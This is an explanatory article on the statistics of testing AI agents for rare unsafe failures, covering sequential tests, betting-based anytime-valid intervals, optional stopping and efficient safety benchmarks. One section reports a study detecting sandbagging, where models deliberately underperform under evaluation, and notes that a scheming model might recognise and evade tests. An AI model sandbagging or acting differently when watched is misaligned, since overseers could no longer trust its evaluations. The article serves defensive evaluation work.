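| Unsafe rate | Safe rate | Minimum average trials if the system is safe | Minimum average trials if it is unsafe | Trials in a fixed-size test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 393 | 188 | 628 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 1,713 | 1,363 | 3,140 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 17,300 | 13,700 | 31,400 |
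| 1% | 0.9% | 50,700 | 49,000 | 102,000 |
| 1% | 0.95% | 206,000 | 203,000 | 418,000 |

The third row has the same two-to-one ratio as the second, but both rates are ten times smaller and the number of trials is ten times larger. To see why, write r for p_s/p_u. When both rates are small, the KL divergence is close to

p_u × (1 − r + r × ln r).

The part in brackets depends only on the ratio, so for a fixed ratio the divergence shrinks in proportion to p_u and the number of trials needed grows as 1/p_u. The minimum is about 17/p_u trials for a two-to-one ratio and about 4/p_u for a ten-to-one ratio. The testers need a certain number of expected failures under the unsafe hypothesis, and rarer failures take more trials to accumulate.

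The last two rows show what happens when the rates close up. Halving the gap from 0.1 to 0.05 percentage points takes about four times as many trials, because the KL divergence between nearby rates is roughly

(p_u − p_s)² / (2p(1 − p)),

where p is a rate in the region of both. The trials pull the total up by an amount proportional to the gap, but that total is made of contributions that have also shrunk in proportion to the gap, so the gap enters twice. *Learning the distribution with largest mean* (2017) gives limits that hold at any distance: the divergence is more than twice the squared gap and less than the squared gap divided by p_u(1 − p_u).

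Because of the p(1 − p) factor in the formula, a gap of a given size is easier to detect near zero than near 50%. Telling 50.1% from 50% would take about 1.3 million trials on average, while telling 0.9% from 1% would take 50,700. Tests for rare failures still require many trials because the gaps that matter are so small, and the low noise near zero only partly offsets this.

For the company, the choice of p_s often matters as much as the limit. If it has good reason to think that its agent is ten times safer than the limit, it can plan a short test. But a test that will also clear an agent only slightly better than the limit needs many trials, however the company analyzes the pass-or-fail results.

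### Designing a test that catches more

The two failure rates, taken as given so far, depend on what the testers do to the agent. A badly flawed agent might make an unauthorised payment in only one of 1,000 sessions with ordinary customers, while an expert who spends a day on the same agent might get it to make one nine times in ten.

Kaur builds this into a measure called the *evidential ceiling*, which is the largest factor by which a single result could shift the odds between elevated and acceptable risk, given a testing budget. Evidence of safety and evidence of danger have separate ceilings. For a set of n prompts, the ceiling for safety is set by a run with no failures, since that is the strongest possible evidence of safety. Regrading or reformatting the results can't raise the ceiling, because it adds no evidence to the original record.

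If an unsafe system fails on 0.1% of prompts and a safe one on 0.05%, a test of 520 prompts can provide at most 0.38 bits of evidence that a system is safe, even if it never fails. That multiplies the odds that it is safe by 1.3. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, it takes 458 prompts without a failure to raise the odds tenfold. If the unsafe rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000 and the safe rate is half that, even 100,000 prompts without a failure can't double the odds.

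The same calculation works for any way of testing. Let q1 be the chance that one run of the procedure produces a failure from an unsafe system, and q0 the chance that it does so from a safe one. The evidence from one clean run of the procedure, which Kaur calls its *per-trial discrimination*, is

κ = log₂((1 − q0)/(1 − q1)) bits,

and n independent clean runs give n × κ. An attack campaign with rates of 0.9 and 0.1 gives log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits, from one replication. A test with rates of 0.001 and 0.0005 gives about 0.0007 bits per prompt, so it takes about 4,400 clean prompts to match the campaign. Here one campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts it contains.

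The comparison is kinder to the prompts than it looks, because it assumes that they all come back clean. A safe system that fails on one prompt in 2,000 would get through 4,400 of them without a failure only about 11% of the time, but it would survive the campaign 90% of the time. Wald's bound takes account of both possible results. With 5% errors, it requires an average of 1.5 campaigns or about 17,300 prompts when the system is safe. (A real test would of course have to run whole campaigns.)

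A campaign that often succeeds against unsafe systems can still provide little evidence of safety when it fails. If it succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems but also 85% of safe ones, a clean result gives only 0.58 bits of evidence. Five clean replications then provide less evidence than one clean replication of a campaign that succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. If the two rates are equal, the KL divergence is zero and the result can't tell safe systems from unsafe ones. Red teams usually report their attack success rate, which on its own cannot distinguish these cases.

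Kaur chose the rates of 0.9 and 0.1 to illustrate the arithmetic and did not measure them in a real campaign. Kaur thinks the most important open question for the argument is whether adaptive attacks can keep finding very rare faults with manageable effort. If they can, the number of trials need not grow as 1/p. Better attacks are useful in practice either way, because a method that doubles the catch rate without producing more failures from safe systems will usually help more than a modest increase in the number of prompts.

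### Measuring the catch rate with positive controls

To estimate q1, the testers need to run the same test on a *positive control*, a system that they know has the fault. The refund company could alter a copy of its agent so that it approves oversized payments when a customer makes a certain kind of appeal, then have red teams attack the copy without telling them what the fault is. The fraction of campaigns that expose the fault is an estimate of q1. The company could estimate q0 by running campaigns against an agent that it has good reason to consider acceptable.

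A few control runs leave a lot of uncertainty. Suppose that nine of ten campaigns expose the altered copy and that one of ten produces a failure from the acceptable agent. Taken at face value, these rates mean that a clean campaign gives 3.17 bits. But the one-sided 95% lower limit for nine successes in ten is 61%, and the matching upper limit for one in ten is 39%. With those rates, a clean campaign gives only 0.62 bits. If the company ran 100 campaigns on each and saw the same proportions, the same calculation with the new limits would give about 2.35 bits. The control runs are part of the work the test requires, because without them the company doesn't know how much evidence a clean result provides.

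Kaur thinks q0 is the harder of the two to estimate, since estimating it requires a system that is actually acceptable. If testers can only put an upper limit on q0, using that limit in the formula at least errs on the side of caution. Kaur adds that laboratories often build models with known faults, but that almost none report how often their tests catch those faults.

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a study by independent researchers and the UK AI Security Institute, reports measured rates for a test meant to detect *sandbagging*, in which a model changes its behaviour because it is under evaluation. The researchers made positive controls by telling models in a system prompt that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. The instruction covered every question in some runs, and in others only the model's weakest category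 of harm or only questions containing a trigger phrase.

Their detector looks for inconsistent answers, such as when a model fails easy questions but passes hard ones. They set its threshold so that it flagged 10% of 171 ordinary models. At that setting, it flagged 90% of the runs in which the model sandbagged on its weakest category and 97% of those with a trigger phrase, but only 35% of the runs in which the model was cautious throughout.

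These figures fit directly into Kaur's formula, with a flag in place of a failure. When a model is not flagged, the result provides 3.17 bits of evidence against the first kind of sandbagging and 4.9 bits against the second, but only 0.47 bits against the third. This third kind, uniform caution, is hard to spot because it looks like the ordinary behaviour of a more cautious model. The researchers therefore added a second check, which compares a model with its own earlier results, and the two checks together caught 94–97% of each kind. That detection rate can't go into the formula without the false-positive rate for the two checks together.

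A control is useful only if it resembles the system the testers are worried about. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested models that sandbagged on instruction, and they warn that a scheming model might vary its answers more cleverly. Kaur makes the same point about red-teaming in general, noting that if the real target recognises the evaluation and the control does not, q1 from the control is too high and a clean result is weaker evidence than the formula indicates.

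### When a clean run outweighs a single failure

People often assume that one failure always tells them more than a clean run. Kaur shows that this depends on the failure rate and the size of the test. Suppose that the safe rate is r times the unsafe rate p, and that both are small. A clean run of n trials adds about n × p × (1 − r) nats in favour of safety. If one of those trials fails, the failure subtracts ln(1/r), and the rest of the trials still count in the system's favour. The evidence from the two results is equally strong, in opposite directions, when

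p = ln(1/r) / (2n × (1 − r)).

With 520 prompts and a safe rate half the unsafe one, a clean run is stronger evidence than a single failure above a rate of 0.133%, or about 1 in 750, and weaker evidence below it.

| Unsafe rate (the safe rate is half) | Evidence from 520 clean prompts | Evidence from one failure in 520 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.78 bits for safety | 2.77 bits for safety |
| 0.5% | 1.88 bits for safety | 0.88 bits for safety |
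| 0.1% | 0.38 bits for safety | 0.63 bits for danger |
| 0.001% | 0.004 bits for safety | 0.996 bits for danger |

In the top two rows, even a single failure counts in favour of safety, as in the first section's example. It is neutral at twice the crossing rate. At very low rates, the evidence from a failure approaches one bit, however large the test, because the failure is twice as likely under the unsafe hypothesis. If the safe rate were a tenth of the unsafe one, the evidence would approach 3.3 bits.

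The refund company's 500 sessions fall below the crossing point. If an unsafe agent fails once in 1,000 sessions and a safe one once in 2,000, the company's clean run supplied 0.36 bits of evidence for safety, whereas a run with one failure would have supplied 0.64 bits against it. The company would have needed about 693 sessions for a clean run to count as much as a run with one failure. With fewer sessions, it would be odd to treat a clean run as reassuring but dismiss a failure as an isolated case.

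### When only a few inputs matter

Two systems may behave differently only in rare sessions. Sessions in which they behave the same add nothing to the running total of evidence, so the total grows in proportion to the share of sessions in which they differ.

In *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, Gaikwad (2025) proved a similar result about training AI systems on human feedback. The proof assumes that people's feedback is misleading on a share α of inputs, and that two possible versions of the truth differ only on those inputs. After n queries, the total KL divergence between the two versions is at most n × α × κ, where κ here is the divergence from one query on an affected input. Choosing queries based on earlier answers doesn't raise this limit, because the learner still can't control how often an affected input arrives.

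Suppose the refund agent's only dangerous sessions are those in which a customer claims to be a manager, and that these make up 1% of all sessions. An unsafe agent fails in half of them and a safe one in 5%. If the agent is safe, each such session provides an average of 0.49 nats of evidence, so by Wald's bound a test needs at least about 5.4 of them on average. If the testers draw sessions at random, they need at least 540 sessions on average. If they also don't record which customers claimed to be managers and only count failures, the minimum rises to about 790.

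A tester who can recognise the affected inputs avoids most of the wasted trials. Gaikwad shows that a learner with a reliable flag for these inputs can concentrate its queries on them, although it still has to look through about 1/α inputs to find each one. Screening a customer's message takes much less work than running and grading a full session, and the refund company could also write the manager sessions itself. About six sessions might then be enough, instead of several hundred. To get a failure rate for real use, the company would have to multiply the result by the share of real sessions that are of this kind, which it must estimate separately. It would also learn nothing about dangers it hadn't thought of.

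### Choosing informative questions

If some questions provide far more information than others, testers could try to find the informative ones in existing data. *Item response theory*, which psychologists developed for examinations, offers a way to do this. In the version that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used, the probability that a model answers a question safely is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

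Here θ is the model's overall level on whatever the benchmark measures. The question's difficulty, b, is the level at which a model has an even chance of passing, and its discrimination, a, measures how sharply that chance changes around that level. The researchers estimated these numbers from 192 language models' answers to a total of 5,255 questions from eight safety benchmarks.

The Fisher information that a question provides about θ is a² × P × (1 − P). It serves the same purpose as the KL divergence. For two models with nearly equal levels, the KL divergence from one question is about half the Fisher information times the squared difference between their levels. A question is most informative when it discriminates sharply and the model has about an even chance of passing it. An adaptive test presents the question that is most informative at the current estimate of θ, updates the estimate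 and repeats the process.

About ten questions chosen this way estimated the full scores on three benchmarks, HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, with 18–34% less error than ten random questions, and cut the cost of running those benchmarks by 97–99%. The model rankings from the ten questions closely matched the full rankings, with correlations of 0.92 to 0.94. The advantage over random selection was largest for very short tests. With 50 questions, random selection estimated the full scores at least as well on five of the eight benchmarks.

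Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, found similar savings on six benchmarks. They judged their short tests by how well the tests reproduced the ranking of models. The short tests needed at least 80% fewer answers wherever they could reach a rank correlation above 0.90, and 99.9% fewer on the benchmark with the largest saving.

Short tests of this kind are useful for checking a model repeatedly during development, or for noticing that an update has changed its behaviour. They don't put a limit on the rate of a rare failure, because they estimate the full HarmBench score, which is an average over a fixed list of prompts. Other models' answers show a lot about which of those prompts tend to produce similar results, so a new model's ten answers only have to place it within a known pattern. Without that pattern, ten answers with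 no failures give a 95% upper limit of 26% on the failure rate.

The precision is also far too low for a strict safety limit. Fixed tests of 25 questions, built to measure the broader traits that the benchmarks share, had a typical error of 4.7 percentage points in the estimated score for refusing harmful requests. That is precise enough to separate a cautious model from a permissive one, but the error is 47 times the refund company's tolerable rate of 0.1%.

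More seriously, the selection method favours the wrong questions for finding a rare fault. By the formula, a question that a model passes 99.9% of the time provides about 1/250 as much information as an equally discriminating question that it passes half the time, so the adaptive test avoids it. The researchers also removed questions on which every model behaved the same way, since these could not distinguish the models, but a fault peculiar to one new model might appear on one of those questions. They collected one answer per question, with randomness in the model's output set to zero, so the data can't show how often a model would fail the same question in repeated attempts.

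Spagliardi and colleagues' results show that a test can rank very safe models well without establishing that their failures are rare. On one benchmark of 1,000 prompts, 67 of 77 models scored above 95%, and item response theory still separated them clearly. But a model that scores 99.9% on those prompts has failed one of them. Even if the prompts were a random sample of real use, the exact 95% upper limit on its failure rate would be 0.47%, nearly five times the refund company's limit. Estimating the model's level more efficiently does not lower that upper limit.

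The refund company could still choose its test questions by how informative they are. It would need questions that separate agents with the payment fault from agents without it, and to find them it would first have to test agents it knows have the fault.

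## Stopping early without losing the guarantee

The result of a fixed-size test often looks clear long before the end, so testers are tempted to stop as soon as it looks good. Suppose the refund company will accept a failure rate of at most 1%. It recalculates the exact 95% upper limit on the failure rate after every session and passes the agent as soon as that limit drops below 1%. This can happen at session 299 with no failures, at session 473 with one, at 628 with two and at 773 with three. For an agent that fails in exactly 1% of sessions, extending the test once raises the chance of passing from 5% to 7.6%, and by session 773 the chance is nearly 11%.

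Statisticians call this problem *optional stopping*, and it gets worse the longer testing continues. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, point out that someone who keeps checking an ordinary significance test is certain to reject a true hypothesis eventually. Patra and Jha (2026), in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, simulated studies comparing two groups that did not differ. When testing stopped at the first significant result in up to 100 checks, 37.6% of the studies reported a difference.

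Stopping early to fail an agent never gives a bad agent an extra chance to pass. The 628-session plan allows two failures, so testers can stop at the third. A test of an agent that fails in 1% of sessions then lasts about 294 sessions on average.

The testers can also stop early to pass an agent if they decide beforehand when to check and divide the permitted 5% risk among the checks. Medical researchers call this a *group-sequential* design. The refund company could pass an agent that has no failures after 349 sessions, or one that has a single failure after 515. An agent whose failure rate is at the limit then has a 3% chance of passing at the first check and a 2% chance at the second. An agent that fails once in 1,000 sessions on average has a 91% chance of passing, including a 71% chance of passing at session 349.

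### Wald's sequential test

Wald's *sequential probability ratio test* lets testers check the results after every session. It uses the running total from the previous section, which is the log likelihood ratio of the safe rate to the unsafe one. The testers choose the two rates and the two error risks. They use these to calculate a pass line and a fail line, and stop when the total reaches either one.

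For a safe rate of 0.1%, an unsafe rate of 1% and 5% errors, the test works like this:

1. Start the total at zero.
2. After each clean session, add ln(0.999/0.99), or 0.00905.
3. After each failure, add ln(0.001/0.01), which is −2.30.
4. Pass the agent if the total reaches ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.94. Fail it if the total drops to −2.94.

An agent with no failures passes after 326 sessions, since 2.94 divided by 0.00905 is 325.4. Each failure adds about 254 clean sessions to the requirement, so an agent with one failure passes at session 581. One failure is never enough to fail the agent, but two are if the second comes by session 185, and three are if the third comes by session 440.

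Wald's lines are slightly approximate because the total usually jumps past a line instead of landing on it. By exact calculation, this test passes the unsafe agent 5.1% of the time and fails the safe one 2.3% of the time. The false-certification risk cannot exceed 1 in 19, or 5.3%. A company that needs a strict 5% limit can raise the pass line to ln 20, or 3.00, which requires six more clean sessions.

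The fixed-size test for the same two rates takes 628 sessions. Wald's test takes about 415 on average if the agent is safe, a saving of 34%, and about 247 if it is unsafe. For an unsafe agent, a fixed plan that stops at the third failure takes 294 on average, so Wald's test saves only about 47 sessions over that plan. With the same test, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report up to 40% fewer trials on average when a dangerous ability is absent.

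An individual test can still run long. About 7% of tests on the safe agent go past 628 sessions. When an agent fails in 0.39% of sessions, the total has no drift, and about a quarter of tests run that long, with an average of around 530 sessions. The company can set a maximum length and refuse to pass any agent that reaches it without a verdict. This makes it harder for good agents to pass but does not raise the risk of false certification.

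Savings reported for tests like this can be too optimistic. *AgentAssay* (2026), which proposes Wald's test for checking whether an update has made an agent worse, gives the example of an agent whose pass rate may have fallen from 90% to 80%. The risk of a false alarm is 5% and the risk of missing the fall is 10%. According to the paper, a fixed test needs about 109 trials, while Wald's test averages 52 if the agent is fine and 34 if it has got worse. But by Wald's lower bound, no test with those error rates can average fewer than about 54 trials in either case, so the saving is at most about half.

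### Evidence as winnings from a bet

A newer family of methods lets testers stop at any point and for any reason, without choosing a stopping rule beforehand. It helps to think of the test as a series of bets against the claim that the agent is unsafe.

Suppose a tester starts with one dollar and bets against the claim that the agent fails in at least 1% of sessions. Each clean session multiplies the tester's money by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.0091, and each failure multiplies it by 0.1. If the agent fails in exactly 1% of sessions, the average multiplier is 0.99 × 1.0091 + 0.01 × 0.1, which is 1, so the bet is fair. If the agent fails more often, the tester loses money on average. Large winnings are therefore evidence that the agent fails in less than 1% of sessions.

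An *e-value* is the result of such a bet. It is never negative and averages at most 1 if the claim is true. An *e-process* is the tester's running balance, which must also average at most 1 no matter when the tester decides to stop.

If the claim is true, *Ville's inequality* limits the chance that the balance ever reaches c dollars to 1/c. To see why, suppose more than 5% of testers reached 20 dollars when betting against a true claim. If each of them stopped there, they alone would bring the average balance across all testers above one dollar, which is impossible in a game that is fair or worse. The company can therefore check the balance after every session and pass the agent if the balance reaches 20 dollars, and an unsafe agent will pass at most 5% of the time.

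This example tracks the log-likelihood ratio from Wald's test, and the system passes when the ratio reaches ln 20. A run with no failures gets there after 332 sessions, compared with 299 in a fixed-size test.

| Failures so far | Fixed plan allowing that many failures | Wald's test | Betting until the balance reaches 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 326 | 332 |
| 1 | 473 | 581 | 587 |
| 2 | 628 | 837 | 842 |
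| 3 | 773 | 1,092 | 1,098 |

The company has to pick one row of the fixed plan before it starts. With Wald's test or the bet, every row stays available during the same test. A clean run takes 33 more sessions because the test has to allow for continuing after a failure. A tester who staked the whole balance on each session being clean would multiply it by 1/0.99 each time and reach 20 dollars after 299 sessions. But the first failure would wipe out the balance, so this bet is equivalent to the clean-run test.

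A safe agent that fails once in 1,000 sessions takes about 445 sessions on average to bring the balance to 20. An unsafe agent usually never reaches 20, so the tester also needs a rule for when to stop testing it. One solution is to run a second bet at the same time, against the claim that the agent is safe.

The tester can change the bet between trials. Zhou and his co-authors also use bets based on an estimate from the earlier results. The guarantee still holds as long as the tester fixes each stake before seeing the outcome. This is useful when the company has little idea how safe its agent is, because a bet designed for a failure rate of 0.1% earns slowly, or even loses money, if the true rate is 0.5%.

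#### Intervals that stay valid

The same idea gives a confidence interval that testers can check at any time. They run a separate bet against every possible failure rate and keep the rates whose bets have not yet reached 20. This produces a new interval after each session, with at least a 95% chance that all these intervals contain the true rate. Statisticians call this a *confidence sequence*, or an *anytime-valid* interval.

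*Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that if the tester may use any stopping rule based on the results, requiring all the intervals to be right is equivalent to requiring only the reported one to be right. One possible rule is to stop at the first interval that misses the true rate. No tester could follow this rule deliberately, but a method that is safe under every rule must be safe under this one too.

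Anytime-valid intervals differ greatly in how well they handle rare failures. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a sensible stopping rule: it stops when the upper limit is no higher than the tolerable rate, or when the lower limit is above it. But its interval extends on each side of the observed rate by

√(ln(2 × log₂(2n)/δ) / 2n),

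where δ is the permitted error. With δ at 5%, a clean run needs about 32,300 trials to bring the upper limit down to 1%, nearly 100 times as many as the bet above. The formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which allows for as much random variation near zero as at 50%. A company testing for rare failures should therefore check how many clean trials a method needs before adopting it.

### Letting results guide the questions

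Zhou and his co-authors let the results determine what to test next, as well as when to stop. Their auditor looks for a *failure mode*, a group of inputs that makes up at least a set share of the total and on which the system's average score is below a threshold. The auditor picks a suspicious group, grades the system's answer to one input from it, updates its estimate of where the system is weak, and repeats.

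The auditor runs two bets. The first is against the claim that no failure mode exists. If its value reaches 20, the auditor reports a failure mode. The second is against the claim that the auditor's search will find one. If its value reaches 20, the system passes. The second bet can't start until the auditor has used up a budget of m observations. Zhou and his co-authors proved that no valid test can do better, because an auditor that has found nothing might still be about to succeed. Before observation m, any test that limits false passes to 5% also passes sound systems at most 5% of the time.

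They tried the method on an AI system that extracts facts about patients' living conditions from clinical notes. Human reviewers had already checked the system's output for 81 notes in 28 categories, 2,268 comparisons in all. The system agreed with the reviewers 88% of the time overall, but its accuracy ranged from 58% to 100% between categories. With the threshold at 83%, the adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories without being given them in advance. In a separate simulation, an auditor given the fault's location could detect it in as few as 15 to 25 observations.

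Such small numbers are possible because the faults were common. With a threshold of 83%, a tester who stakes everything on each answer being correct can reach 20 dollars after 17 correct answers in a row. With a threshold of 99%, the tester would need 299. Adaptive selection does not make a rare failure within a chosen group easier to rule out.

A pass also means little if the auditor searches badly. In the simulation, auditors with a fixed sampling plan often passed systems that had a failure mode. Those verdicts were correct only in the sense that the auditor's strategy would not find the failure mode. Zhou and his co-authors show that a pass implies the absence of failure modes only in the limit of a large budget, and only if the auditor is certain to eventually find a failure mode when one exists.

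#### Saving on grading

*CELEUS* (2026) describes how to estimate a model's average error on a large pool of questions while grading only some of its answers. A smaller model helps predict the errors on the ungraded answers. The method then chooses answers to grade where the prediction is likely to be wrong. It gives each graded answer a weight that depends inversely on its chance of being chosen, so that the selection doesn't bias the estimate. Grading stops when an anytime-valid 95% interval is at most 5 percentage points wide.

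The researchers compared this with a standard betting method that picks questions at random:

| Task | Questions in the pool | Graded by the standard method | Graded by CELEUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of sentences (SST-2) | 68,221 | 6,889 | 3,156 |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 115,700 | 8,144 | 3,242 |
| Topics of news stories (AG News) | 127,600 | 15,336 | 5,840 |

The method reduces the amount of grading, which can be expensive when people do it, by 54–62%. It doesn't reduce the need to run the model on the whole pool, because it uses all of the model's answers to start choosing which to grade.

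The paper also shows that a guarantee can fail when the analysis changes during the test. An earlier method, Cer-Eval, divides the questions into groups and revises the groups as results come in, but its proof assumes the groups are fixed. In a simulation designed to expose this problem, Cer-Eval's supposed 95% interval missed the true value 16.1% of the time when the test stopped, compared with 2.1% for the CELEUS interval.

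For a strict safety limit, CELEUS has the same weakness as other methods that use Hoeffding's inequality. To generalize from the pool to the wider population of questions, it widens the interval on each side by a margin that depends only on the pool's size. With 68,221 questions, the margin is 0.57 percentage points, so even a model that answered every question correctly would have an upper limit of at least 0.57% on its error rate. Supporting a limit of 1 in 1,000 would take a pool of more than 2 million questions, compared with 2,995 clean trials under the exact method.

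Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, use the records of earlier models to predict which questions a new model will get right. They use these predictions to choose the next question, and they calculate an anytime-valid interval after each answer. In their preliminary experiments on synthetic data, picking questions at random sometimes worked better than the more elaborate rules.

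An adaptive method can do worse than random selection for two reasons. The predictions can be wrong, which slows the growth of the bets. And if the rule almost never picks certain questions, an answer to one of them gets a very large weight, so the tester has to keep bets small to avoid risking a negative balance. For example, if the rule picks some question only a tenth as often as random selection would, the largest allowed bet against a very low candidate rate is about a tenth as large. A company considering an adaptive method should therefore first compare it with random selection on past data.

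### Stopping when the estimate is precise enough

The UK AI Security Institute has released optstop, a free package that works with its evaluation software, Inspect. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes its stopping rule. After each batch of results, optstop calculates a 97% *credible interval*, a range that contains the true score with 97% probability according to a Bayesian model. It stops testing when the interval is narrower than a chosen width, which was 5 percentage points in the main experiments. It applies this rule both to repeated attempts at one question and to the average over a whole task. It can also stop before reaching the chosen width if the interval has almost stopped shrinking.

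Pilditch tested optstop in nine settings, which combined three kinds of score (right or wrong, a rating from 0 to 10, and a continuous score) with low, middling and high performance. Each setting had about 200 questions with ten attempts at each. Pilditch ran all the planned trials and recorded when optstop would have stopped, to compare the shortened test with the full one on the same data. Stopping early would have cut 57–97% of the trials, and 59–84% for right-or-wrong scores. It would have changed the average score by only 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1.

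These results show that many evaluations run longer than needed to describe average performance, but not that the shortened tests could support a safety limit.

After a run with no failures, the interval starts at or near zero, so its width is about the same as the upper limit on the failure rate. Stopping when the interval is 5 points wide therefore certifies a failure rate below about 5%, whatever limit the company had in mind. With a simple Bayesian model that treats all failure rates as equally likely beforehand, a 97% interval shrinks to 5 points after 68 clean trials. An agent that fails in 1% of sessions has about a 50% chance of getting that far without a failure. (The more complex model in optstop would stop at a somewhat different point.)

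The rule also stops testing soonest when rates are near 0% or 100%, because intervals narrow fastest there. These are the rates for which safety claims need the most trials. When Pilditch tested a model that solved about 5% of a set of hard mathematics problems, the rule stopped the test after 318 of 2,000 trials.

To guard against missing rare events, optstop multiplies the width of the interval by five before comparing it with the target when the estimated score is below 1%, so a 5-point target becomes a 1-point target. In the simple model, a clean run then takes 348 trials and gives an upper limit of 1%. None of the nine settings had a score low enough to trigger this adjustment, so Pilditch tested it separately on simulated data with a success rate of 0.65%. The adjustment increased the number of trials before stopping from 120 to 910 and lowered the estimated rate from 2.7% to 0.8%.

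In that simulation, however, Pilditch set the adjustment to apply to estimates below 10% instead of the usual 1%. An estimate of 2.7% would not have triggered it under the usual setting, so the test might still have stopped early.

Optstop applies extra caution only to low scores, because Pilditch designed it to catch rare successes at difficult tasks. For that caution to apply to a very safe agent, a company needs to score a failure as 1, which puts the agent's score near zero. Many safety benchmarks score a safe session as 1 instead, so the same agent scores near 100% and gets no extra caution.

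Setting a narrower target width is not enough to reach a limit of 1 in 1,000. In the simple model, a width of 0.1 percentage points would take 3,504 clean trials. But for right-or-wrong scores, optstop's model keeps every question's estimated rate between 0.25% and 99.75% for numerical stability, so its upper limit on the average failure rate can never drop below 1 in 400. The intervals can also be too narrow. In simulations with true rates between 10% and 90%, intervals that should have contained the true rate 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time.

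The company could still use optstop to save trials on tasks where it only wants an average score, and use the saved trials for the safety limit. For that limit, it needs a stopping rule that compares the upper limit with the tolerable rate.

### Does Bayesian inference need to allow for early stopping?

Pilditch defends the use of Bayesian intervals with the *Stopping Rule Principle*, which says that conclusions should not depend on why the testers stopped. The testers start with a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates, and update it with the results. The updated probabilities, called the posterior, depend only on the prior and on how likely the results are under each rate. Suppose two companies each see 300 clean sessions, one because it had planned 300 and the other because it stopped when the results looked good. These results are equally likely under any given failure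 rate in both cases, so companies with the same prior should reach the same conclusion.

Critics reply that stopping at a favourable moment still lets more bad agents through. Suppose the refund company treats all failure rates as equally likely beforehand, checks after every session, and passes the agent once there is a 95% probability that its failure rate is below 1%. The agent can then pass at session 298 with no failures, 472 with one, 627 with two or 772 with three. Each of these points is one session earlier than in the example that opened this section. An agent that fails in exactly 1% of sessions has about an 11% chance of passing by session 772, as in that example.

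Both arguments are correct, but they concern different probabilities. The critics calculate the chance that an unsafe agent passes, while the Bayesian calculates the chance that an agent that passed is safe. If the failure rates of the agents the company tests follow the prior, at least 95% of the agents that pass will have failure rates below the limit, whatever the stopping rule. Patra and Jha call this guarantee "coherence given the prior" and note that it is only as good as the prior and the model.

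The prior in this example describes real agents poorly. Developers usually work on an agent until it does well in their own tests, so the agents they submit could easily cluster just above the limit. If all of them were just above it, every pass would be a mistake, and checking repeatedly up to session 773 would roughly double the number of mistakes. A regulator who cannot verify the developer's prior has good reason to insist on a limit on mistaken passes that holds for every unsafe agent.

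Polson and colleagues identify where the Bayesian and betting approaches differ. A *Bayes factor* is the probability of the results under one hypothesis divided by their probability under another, each averaged over the failure rates that the hypothesis allows. It behaves like a fair bet if an unsafe agent's failure rate is drawn from the prior, but not necessarily for each particular unsafe rate.

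The chance of a false pass at a particular unsafe rate can be much higher than the average over all unsafe rates. Suppose the company treats all rates below 1% as equally likely under the safe hypothesis and all rates above 1% as equally likely under the unsafe one. The Bayes factor in favour of safety then reaches 20 after only 18 sessions without a failure. The average chance of a false pass across the unsafe rates is 4.4%, within the promised 5%, because most of those rates are far above 1%. But an agent that fails in 1% of sessions has an 83% chance of getting through 18 sessions without a failure.

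The company can avoid this by comparing the safe rates with a failure rate of exactly 1%, the unsafe rate that is hardest to rule out. The Bayes factor is then a valid bet against every unsafe rate, and it reaches 20 after 449 clean sessions. The prior over the safe rates still affects how quickly a good agent passes, but a bad choice can no longer raise the risk of false certification above 5%.

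## What prior evidence and the cost of error change

The refund company knows some things about its agent before testing it, such as how earlier versions behaved and whether other software checks the payments. A Bayesian calculation can combine this knowledge with the test results, but it needs a prior. If the tests find no failures, the choice of prior can affect the conclusion more than the tests do.

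### How a clean run changes a belief

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each failure rate by the chance that an agent with that rate would produce the observed results, then rescales the products so that they add up to 1. For n clean trials, that chance is (1 − p)ⁿ. If the prior treats all rates as equally likely, the probability that the rate is below p0 becomes

1 − (1 − p0)^(n+1).

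A uniform prior adds one trial to the clean-run formula, so it reduces the number of clean trials required by only one. With that prior, after 500 clean sessions, the company's agent has a 39% probability of meeting the limit of 1 in 1,000.

The uniform prior gives no weight to a failure rate of exactly zero, so no number of clean sessions could convince its user that the agent is perfect. Suppose that the company instead puts half the prior weight on zero and spreads the other half evenly over all rates from 0 to 100%. A perfect agent always has a clean run. For an imperfect one, the chance of n clean trials, averaged over all the rates, is 1/(n + 1). The probability that the agent is perfect is then

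(n + 1) / (n + 2).

After 99 trials without a failure, the probability that the agent is perfect rises from 50% to 99%. But an agent that fails once in 100 sessions has a 37% chance of getting through 99 sessions without a failure, so the test alone cannot justify that much confidence. Most of the confidence comes from assuming that imperfect agents fail half the time on average, so nearly all of them would have failed early in the test. If the company instead assumes that an imperfect agent fails in at most 1% of sessions, with all rates up to 1% equally likely, the same 99 trials raise the probability from 50% to only 61%.

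The company may care less about the failure rate than about whether the next m sessions will go well. Under the uniform prior, the chance that they are all clean is the average of (1 − p)^(n+m) divided by the average of (1 − p)ⁿ, or

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1).

When m equals n, this probability is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), which is just over one half. Five hundred clean sessions give about an even chance of 500 more, and about 1 chance in 2,000 of a million more. For a 95% chance of a clean million, the company would first need about 19 million clean sessions. The figure in the first section was 58 million because it required 95% confidence that the failure rate was low enough to give a 95% chance of a clean million.

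### When the evidence is enough to act on

A probability does not settle whether to release the agent, because the two possible mistakes have different costs. Kaur derives a rule from the *loss ratio*, L, which is the cost of releasing an unsafe system divided by the cost of delaying a safe one unnecessarily. Releasing is the better choice when

probability unsafe × cost of an unsafe release ≤ probability safe × cost of a needless delay.

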